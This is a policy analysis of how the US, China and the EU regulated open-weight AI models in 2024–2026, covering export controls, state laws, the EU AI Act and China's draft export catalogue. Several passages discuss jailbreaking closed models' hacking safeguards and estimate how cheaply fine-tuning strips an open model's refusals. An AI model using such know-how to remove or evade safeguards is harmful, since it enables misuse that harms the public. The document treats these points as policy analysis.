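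### From study to encouragement

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that asked the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The order said that publishing weights could greatly help research and innovation, but could also let people remove a model's safeguards. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, had 270 days to recommend a policy.

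NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. It advised the government not to restrict the weights of models then available, but to prepare in case later models needed restrictions. Officials would collect evidence about capabilities and misuse, compare it with thresholds, and act if a model crossed them, possibly by limiting access to its weights.

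NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. That was a fair reading in 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had not shown an added risk. But waiting makes sense only if somebody is monitoring the models and knows what evidence would justify restrictions. The government has done some monitoring, and by August 2026 CAISI had released five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to Just Security. The government does not appear to have set thresholds for restricting models, and *Beyond the Binary* found in February 2026 that no standard for deciding when to release advanced models openly had been commonly adopted anywhere.

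The Biden administration's last major AI rule controlled closed model weights but not published ones. The rule of 13 January 2025, best known for its worldwide limits on chip exports, created an export category called 4E091 for the weights of certain closed models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. Gradient Flow's *Navigating Washington’s New Frontier on AI Controls* puts the category's threshold at about 10²⁶ training operations. Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt, since there is little point in guarding weights when equally good ones are free to download. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

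Exempting published weights also avoided a practical problem. An earlier Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would be easy to get around. It says officials should decide how each model may be released based on that model's risks, instead of trying to keep public information from particular countries.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day in office, and in May 2025 his Commerce Department said it would not enforce the January rule. The department formally withdrew it on 16 November 2026 in a new rule, which states that the old one "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

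The Trump administration then encouraged open weights in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, presented the plan as a way to make the United States other countries' preferred partner in AI (Kratsios 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*). The plan lets developers decide whether to publish their models and calls for government support of open models, because start-ups can build on them without depending on one vendor and because American ones could become a world standard. It also directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, including for alignment with Communist Party talking points.

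Congress added the first binding limit that December. The annual defence bill ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*).

### June 2026: the order against two closed models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Lawfare describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

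The department used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which lets the government notify one company that it needs a licence for a particular export without first publishing a rule. It is unclear whether the letter fitted this case, because Anthropic's customers sent prompts and received text, while the weights stayed on servers belonging to Anthropic or its hosts. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a provider that answers a foreigner's prompt has exported anything.

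Publishing a model's weights looks much more like an export than sending someone a reply from the model does, because foreigners receive the whole model. Yet American export rules generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. So on the government's reading, a single reply from Fable 5 could need a licence, while a developer could publish the weights of an equally capable model without one.

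Officials cited a possible jailbreak of the models' hacking safeguards. A group of security experts wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, explains the objection in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026). Stamos thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, and especially good at writing exploits, but not uniquely good. Anthropic had retrained Fable, the public version, to refuse offensive hacking work, and a separate classifier could end a suspicious session.

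Stamos's argument about Fable is stronger than his argument about Mythos. The government could reasonably worry about Mythos, which was then the best available model at writing exploits, but it did not publicly explain why a jailbreak of Fable was worse than what an attacker could already do with other models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, as Lawfare notes, and within days anyone could download it. GLM-5.2 was weaker at hacking than the newest closed models, but it would build exploits without a jailbreak.

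### July and August: threats, and a voluntary framework

The administration turned its attention to Chinese models in July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Companies need a licence to send controlled American goods or technology to foreign organisations on the Entity List, which the Commerce Department maintains. Sharma adds that the White House was reportedly considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reported that officials preferred banning specific models to a blanket ban.

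Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used advanced chips, some of them in Thailand, and had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. Moonshot says K3's gains came from changes in its architecture, not from distillation. Dean Ball, a senior figure at OpenAI, also doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance, even though OpenAI would benefit from limits on K3. The dates give this view some support. Because of the June order, Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. That is enough time for some late fine-tuning, but probably not for distillation to account for most of K3's ability.

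The complaints about distillation and chip smuggling also concern how Moonshot made K3. They would apply even if Moonshot had kept the weights private, but not to a dangerous open-weight model that an American company had trained honestly.

Uren wrote on 24 July that new Entity List designations seemed certain. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that none had followed by mid-October. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", but "postponed" would be a safer word than "declined". *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh) reports that a source at a leading Chinese laboratory was still worried about a ban in November.

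In August, the White House introduced a voluntary testing framework under which the government reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk. The Next Web reported that the framework did not cover open models at first. If the aim is to find dangerous skills before release, open models should have come first, because only closed developers can still act on what they learn after launch.

The gap may exist because a voluntary scheme depends on companies that want to stay on good terms with the American government, and the strongest open-weight models of the summer came from Beijing. But CAISI and its British counterpart had just tested K3 through Moonshot's own service, before the weights were public, and Amazon and Nvidia could submit their open-weight models as easily as OpenAI submits a closed one.

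### What Congress has proposed

Representative Gabe Evans introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026). A subcommittee passed it five days later. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to using American open models and help companies and start-ups overcome them, without restricting anyone. The department would also have to assess models from foreign adversaries and publish the results, according to Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The assessment would cover the models' safeguards against misuse, the help they could give with chemical, biological and nuclear threats, censorship, and data security, and would compare them with American models on cost, performance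 and adoption. By the sponsor's description, the required risk assessment covers only foreign models, so the department could promote an American open-weight model without first checking whether it was dangerous.

Other bills would keep Chinese models out of government. According to MeriTalk, the No Adversarial AI Act, as introduced, would bar federal agencies from using AI from companies tied to foreign adversaries unless Congress and the White House budget office approved. Zhou explains that the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted model, so an American company could lose federal customers because of the model inside its product. The bill has limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

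The Senate's defence bill for 2027, still a proposal in mid-October, contains a similar rule for the Pentagon. Section 1651 names ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (listed as Zhipu). It also covers "derivative models", which it defines as models substantially derived from a listed company's model by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.

Two more proposals concern dangerous AI regardless of where it comes from. In July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow a model it considered too dangerous. The companies would have to build the technical means to comply, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). An open-weight developer could switch off its own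 service, but no company can switch off private copies. The bill could therefore prevent a covered company from lawfully publishing weights, unless it is read loosely enough to exclude private copies, which are the hardest to control.

The other is a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that large frontier developers would have to publish safety plans, disclose their risk assessments before each release and undergo an independent audit every six months. The draft would also establish CAISI in law and give it more than $300 million over three years, well above the $60 million a year that the Just Security author thinks regular testing needs. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI.

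### The November rule on computing power

The Commerce Department's main new restriction of the autumn targets Chinese developers' access to computing power, before they have a model to publish. Existing controls covered chips sent to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. Singh cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026.

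Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, chip exporters need a licence if a data centre will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each of them sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, training a model the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which Epoch AI estimates took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, would take

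9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds

or slightly over a year. Developers could still fine-tune and test models below the limit, but they would struggle to train a new flagship there. The limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the chips among several buildings. Because the licence attaches to the chips, the department also doesn't have to argue that remote use is itself an export, the question that its June letter left open.

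Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5, was late by the end of November, and a source told Reuters the rule could delay it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said its major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all overseas computing power. Both predictions come from VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule is very unlikely to have caused GLM-5.5 to miss its expected November date, because operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, but it may lengthen the delay.

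Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that the rule's effect would differ between companies. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on Chinese chips. If one of these companies can train a flagship model in China, the rule will add little to defenders' preparation time, because that time ends when the fastest developer publishes its model. The rule also does not slow American developers of open-weight models.

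### What state laws say about altered copies

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
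| In force | Never | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable harm | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| Copies that others alter | Mostly the original developer's responsibility | No duty to control them | No duty to control them |

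SB 1047 would have affected open release far more than the other two. The original developer's duty of care would have extended to modified versions of its model unless the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so before publishing a model, a developer would have had to consider what it could do without refusals. The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down, but after amendments this covered only copies they controlled.

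Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Open-weight models have since strengthened that objection. Epoch estimates that training DeepSeek V4 Pro took less than a tenth of the computation needed for SB 53 to apply.

SB 53 covers open-weight and proprietary models alike, and mostly requires paperwork. Making a frontier model available for others to modify or copy counts as deploying it, and the developer must first publish a report on the model. The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law does not forbid any release, and someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a modest budget does not become a frontier developer. Many other AI laws also do not yet distinguish open-weight from proprietary models (Cooley, *Unlocking the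 Weights*, 2026).

New York came closer to setting a limit. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the negotiated version dropped that prohibition. The June bill also counted some models distilled from a frontier model, so it would have applied to developers who needed much less computation.

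### Defining a banned model

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A law would first have to define what it bans. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* gives some hard cases: an American company runs a Chinese model on its own servers, a US start-up improves a Chinese model, or someone hosts the improved version in Europe.

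A regulator could blacklist exact files, since software can compute a short fingerprint for any file and check it against the list. But changing one weight changes the fingerprint, and ordinary compression changes nearly all the weights. A rule based on a model's ancestry, like section 1651, avoids this loophole but is much harder to apply. Configuration files revealed that Rakuten had used DeepSeek V3, but a more secretive company could have edited them. Distillation is even harder to detect, because the new model may share no weights with the old one. Contractors also can't tell from the word "substantially" how many Chinese-written training examples are too many.

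Enforcing a limit based on capability would not require tracing a model's origins, but someone would have to test every altered version or assume that each is as dangerous as the original.

### A ban on publishing or downloading

A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models would apply to developers within reach of American courts, such as Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI. Moonshot and Z.ai, whose models prompted most of the alarm in 2026, could legally continue. A ban on downloading would apply to American users. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a version of this in January 2025, in a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology. The government would have to search private computers to enforce a download ban against people who already had the files.

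Sharma writes that a true download ban may not be lawful. One obstacle is that the emergency-powers statute behind most American sanctions exempts "informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Congress could override the exemption with a new statute, but that statute would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights fit that description less well because nobody can read them as an argument, although researchers do study them and publish them as part of scientific work. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*,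 another appeals court accepted that code could be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

A weights ban based on a model's tested ability to build exploits or help make pathogens could follow the reasoning in *Corley*. A ban based on a model's answers about Tiananmen Square would be much harder to defend. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

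Vagle argues that any licensing regime for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though the legal question is open. One model is the Supreme Court's rules for film censorship, which required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Applied to weights, these rules would put the burden of proof on the government, whereas advocates of a danger threshold usually want it on developers. The rules would also require tests that regulators can finish in weeks.

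### Duties on hosts and cloud companies

Few customers own the hardware needed to run the largest open-weight models, so rules for companies that host these models would cover most business use. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints, and large cloud companies are an obvious candidate.

The ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software is a limited precedent for a ban on hosting Chinese models. Antivirus software needs constant updates, and the government cut them off in September 2024, so the copies on people's computers soon lost much of their value. But a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 will work as well in five years as it does today. A ban on hosting would also not cover servers in other countries or copies on private machines, including those owned by criminals.

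A duty to test and monitor may be more useful than a ban. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major American provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Its documentation now leaves customers to evaluate models that Microsoft does not sell directly. A rule could require hosts to screen for requests for the most dangerous help and to close abusive accounts, whichever country's model they run. That would restore some system-level safeguards for hosted copies, but it would reduce the privacy that many customers want.

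The free-speech objection is weaker for a company that sells computing by the hour than for a site such as Hugging Face, which publishes files for others to read and study. But the order in *Corley* also covered links to the banned program, so the objection would not necessarily protect a download site.

### Procurement rules

Procurement rules are the easiest kind to defend in court because the government can decide what it buys. They bind only agencies and their suppliers, so they protect government systems but do almost nothing to stop criminals from using their own copies of the models.

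The FIREWALL Act could still have a large influence on business. Just Security reports that the programming tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Z.ai's models. If the Act became law, a company that sells such a tool would have to build a separate product for federal customers, drop the Chinese models or give up federal sales. Zhou expects the proposals alone to make some contractors cautious.

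Sharma compares these efforts with the removal of Huawei equipment from rural telephone networks. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion for the removal, but the approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and the work is still unfinished after six years. Replacing a model is usually far cheaper than replacing a radio mast, but it becomes expensive when an organisation has built fine-tuned versions, tools and staff training around one family of models. This is a reason to decide the rules early.

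### Sanctions on developers

An Entity List designation restricts what companies may send to the listed firm, but it does not stop Americans from downloading what the firm publishes. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 and has since released some of the strongest open-weight models, so designating Moonshot might not stop its releases either.

Treasury sanctions are harsher because they forbid Americans to do business with the target. Their effect on a published model would depend on its licence. Large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3, and sanctions would make that agreement illegal. GLM-5.2's MIT licence requires no payment or further contact with Z.ai, so a host could probably keep offering the model, although its lawyers might advise against it. Sanctions could therefore do much more harm to a developer that kept some commercial control over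 its model than to one that gave it away.

A bill before the U.S. Congress, from Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, targets foreign adversaries that extract key features of closed American models. Punishing fraud or theft raises few free-speech problems because the offence is separate from publishing the model. For the same reason, such a penalty cannot deter a developer from publishing a dangerous model that it trained legally.

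### Liability

Legislators could also let victims sue. A developer that expected to pay for the harm its model caused would have a reason to test altered versions, and legislators wouldn't have to set a threshold in advance. But lawsuits work only against defendants who can pay and are within a court's reach. Moonshot has few reasons to honour an American judgment, and the person who removed a model's refusals may be anonymous.

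Victims would also need evidence of which model the attacker used. Hugging Face did not have that evidence when it first described the July attack. Even with it, a court might blame only the attacker, or find that another model would have given the same help.

Courts have allowed people to sue publishers over dangerous instructions only in narrow circumstances. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. Most developers of open-weight models have no such intent, so a law that held them liable for merely foreseeable misuse would be harder to defend in court.

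The executive order that the White House reportedly considered would have made hosts liable instead of developers. Hosts are easier to find and can pay damages, but they would probably drop any model that worried their insurers, including some that help defenders.

### Why closed models faced restrictions first

By December 2026 the Commerce Department had restricted two American closed models because someone might bypass their safeguards. It had taken no comparable step against GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3, whose safeguards anyone could remove. OpenAI had let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6, another closed model. The August framework covered only closed models.

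The difference in capability explains part of this. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were better at hacking than any model people could download in June, and a government worried about the most dangerous skills would start with the strongest models. This explanation became weaker in August, when GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

Officials justified the June order by the risk of a jailbreak, but in July Kratsios and Bessent spoke about Chinese models mainly as the product of theft. The remedies the government has threatened or adopted fit a concern with theft. They are sanctions, chip controls and protection against distillation. According to Zhou, David Sacks has suggested that companies' own defences against distillation could reduce the need for government action on open models. Anthropic says its defences cut the amount of reasoning others can extract from Claude by 90–99%.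 If so, they may slow its rivals, but they do not make any published model safer.

The government also had far more power over Anthropic. It took Fable 5 offline worldwide with one letter, but it could not have recalled GLM-5.2 that way. A policy that uses whatever power is available will keep falling hardest on developers who can still monitor and withdraw their models, and it gives a company that fears such an order a reason to publish its weights. The administration could correct this by extending the August framework to American open-weight models and asking for the test before release, when developers can still withhold the weights.

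## How China, the European Union and the United Kingdom have responded

China's government, unlike the US government, can stop Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek from publishing a model. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on the weights of the country's largest models, but developers could still publish those weights under an automatic licence. The European Union has binding safety duties for the largest open-weight models. Britain tests models and warns defenders, but has no law on open weights.

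### China's two aims

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He then said that AI must stay secure and controllable, and closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Webster disagrees with some listeners, who concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risk.

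Openness has served China well so far. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen. She describes a loop in which wide use helps developers improve their models, which then attract more users. Webster adds that open release helps start-ups attract investors and staff, and that it suits companies with too few chips to serve every customer themselves. Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once supplied to poorer countries, which was cheap but took a long time to replace.

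China's official policy also includes help for developing countries, a promise that the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* traces through government documents from 2023 onwards. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports the Commerce Ministry as saying that technology exports among the organization's members for training, sharing and rule-making will get extra support. Membership could become valuable if the ministry starts refusing licences for exports to non-members.

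Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* warned in December 2025 that none of this guarantees that open releases will continue. The Chinese government could have blocked DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster infers that officials did not see them as an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents using the models would change their minds, because people in China pass several identity checks to get online and the strongest models need very expensive hardware. He thinks a threat to China's own computer systems would be more likely to change them.

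### From private meetings to a published draft

Officials were already discussing limits when Xi spoke. Reuters had reported nine days earlier that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss foreign access to their most advanced models. The talks covered both closed and open models, and any limits might apply only to future ones, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Later in July the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting chip companies, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

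On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, which proposes 40 additions to the country's export catalogue. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its translation of the 2025 edition that the first part of the catalogue lists technologies nobody may export, and the second lists those whose export is restricted. Of the 23 proposed AI entries, six are prohibitions and 17 are restrictions, according to the Beijing law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

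One restricted entry covers the core technology of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model falls under it by meeting any one of these tests:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, no released Chinese model had reached this by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵.
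- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the global top ten for overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety, training efficiency or another such measure. The ministries do not say whose rankings count.

The size test will soon cover many more models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Smaller models can also be dangerous. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at building exploits when it came out, but with 753 billion parameters, it would have needed a top-ten ranking to fall under this entry.

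The draft also prohibits exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and disguises it from detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It only restricts exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A model like GLM-5.3 can both find a flaw and write the program that exploits it, so its treatment depends largely on how officials classify general-purpose models. None of the AI entries Akin lists concerns biological skill, though the draft separately prohibits exports of gain-of-function laboratory techniques, which can make pathogens more dangerous.

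### Whether the draft reaches published weights

The controls would not apply to weights that are already public, so anyone could still copy Kimi K3. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), which reprints the ministry's answers to questions, presents this exemption as part of a policy of encouraging open source.

Publishing restricted weights for the first time would count as an export. The ministry proposes an automatic licence for such exports and says they could essentially go ahead as soon as the developer files the paperwork. The licence would cover only restricted technology. If officials decided that a model fell under the prohibition on malicious-code technology, its developer could not lawfully publish it. This prohibition is the only part of the draft that resembles the danger threshold Western advocates of limits want.

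The draft would treat other ways of serving foreigners differently:

| What the developer does with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app or programming interface | No export control |
| Runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to one foreign customer to run | Licence needed |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Automatic licence |

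The draft's aim may be to keep control of commercial deals, which would help explain why a company would face more scrutiny for giving weights to one foreign bank than for releasing them to the whole world. ChinaTalk groups the frontier-model entry with the controls that mainly protect intellectual property, and notes that open-weight developers still keep their training data and training code private. The draft would protect that data and code while allowing developers to release the weights.

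CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a potential shift in China's longstanding embrace of open-weight models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, written before the draft, predicted a mixture of opening up and closing off, which better describes what the ministry proposed. A larger shift could come from the licence requirement, because once every large release needs a licence, officials can make one harder to get without creating a new system.

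The timing and the targets both support Webster's guess about what would worry Beijing. Two months after he wrote, the ministry justified the controls partly by the danger that hostile groups might use such technology against critical infrastructure and government systems. Ding and Anderson report another explanation in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, from Charles Li, the TeamT5 analyst who tracks Chinese hackers. He says Beijing increasingly sees hacking ability as a strategic asset. The explanations could both be true, since a government can fear how others would use a tool and also want to keep it for itself.

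### What has changed in practice

The catalogue still appears to be a draft. The public could comment until 15 November, and on 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described it as a proposal.

However, one duty took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before exporting any technology on the proposed list. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue. Registration does not require permission, and JT&N warns companies not to confuse it with a licence. The announcement does not list open release among the activities that companies must register, but the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open release. On 22 October a state-media account said that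 DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and foreign licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Moonshot presumably had to register Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it on 4 November, because it shares a base with K3, which is over the size limit.

Some developers have become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking skills of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. They link these decisions to the government's proposal, but some of the caution began earlier. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing in August, and Alibaba had already kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons. ChinaTalk points out that the draft also gives developers a reason to hurry,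 because the final rules will not cover anything published before them.

In early November, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up work on safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, and an official said the country meant to build security into the development process. If the standards required tests of altered models before publication, they would do more for safety than the export licence, which the ministry would grant without judging how dangerous the model is.

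### What open models escape under European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Under Article 53, the developer must:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data.

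Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. The lawmakers reasoned that a published model is already fairly transparent. They kept the last two duties because weights reveal little about the training data.

For a model to qualify, its developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, says in guidelines from July 2025 that a licence does not qualify if it requires a separate commercial agreement for particular uses or sets limits based on the number of users. Moonshot requires a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to Kimi K3, so K3 probably does not qualify. Amazon's Ergo is a harder case. The guidelines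 allow proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, so whether Ergo qualifies depends largely on what its acceptable use policy forbids.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that come from the most capable models and could spread widely through society. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can add models below that threshold because of their capabilities or reach. Being able to inspect a model does not make it less useful to an attacker, and the Act's preamble states that a model's transparency is not enough to excuse its developer from these duties.

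The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, including with adversarial attacks, and must assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. The preamble calls early notice especially valuable for models planned for open release, because safety measures are harder to impose after release.

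Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained with 3% less computation than the EU threshold. The margin of error on such estimates is much larger than 3%, so the model could be on either side. If it is below the threshold and its licence qualifies, DeepSeek has only the copyright and training-data duties unless the Commission intervenes.

### Who answers for an altered copy

Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and someone else downloads it and removes its refusals. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second person becomes the provider of a new model, with duties of their own, if the alteration takes more than a third of the computation used for the original:

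2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 6.7 × 10²⁴ operations

Fine-tuning takes roughly six operations for each token of training text and each weight that is active while the model reads it. If the model uses 50 billion of its weights at a time and the person trains it on 20 million tokens, the alteration takes

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁷) = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is about a millionth of what the guidelines require, so the person who removed the refusals is not a provider of a general-purpose model. Yet removing them may have changed how dangerous the model is more than anything else that happened after its release.

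The Commission chose a high threshold so that thousands of small companies would not be regulated as developers for adapting a model to their own documents. It expected few alterations to reach the threshold at first. But the amount of computation used is a poor measure of how much an alteration changes the risk. A threshold based on what changed, such as whether a model still refuses to help with weapons, would fit the problem better, but it would require testing a great many copies.

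Anyone who offers a chatbot built on the altered model in Europe, including the person who altered it, takes on some legal duties for that product. National criminal law still applies to crimes committed with it. A site that hosts the altered model for download does not become its provider.

Under the EU's AI Act, the main legal burden is on the original developer, before release. The Act's preamble lists the possibility of removing a model's safeguards among the factors that affect systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, which calls for safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks and suit the way the developer plans to release the model. No developer has shown that a frontier-sized model can meet this standard against a determined attacker. A developer could still comply by showing that the model is acceptably safe without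 its refusals, as OpenAI tried to do with gpt-oss. If it isn't, the developer would have to keep the weights private under a strict reading of the code, which would in effect limit how dangerous an open-weight model could be, even though the EU has not passed a ban.

The code's rules on theft are less strict. Developers do not have to meet its security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. As with the American export rule of January 2025, each stronger open-weight release leaves other developers with fewer models they must protect.

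### Europe's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply, but newer models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 get no grace period.

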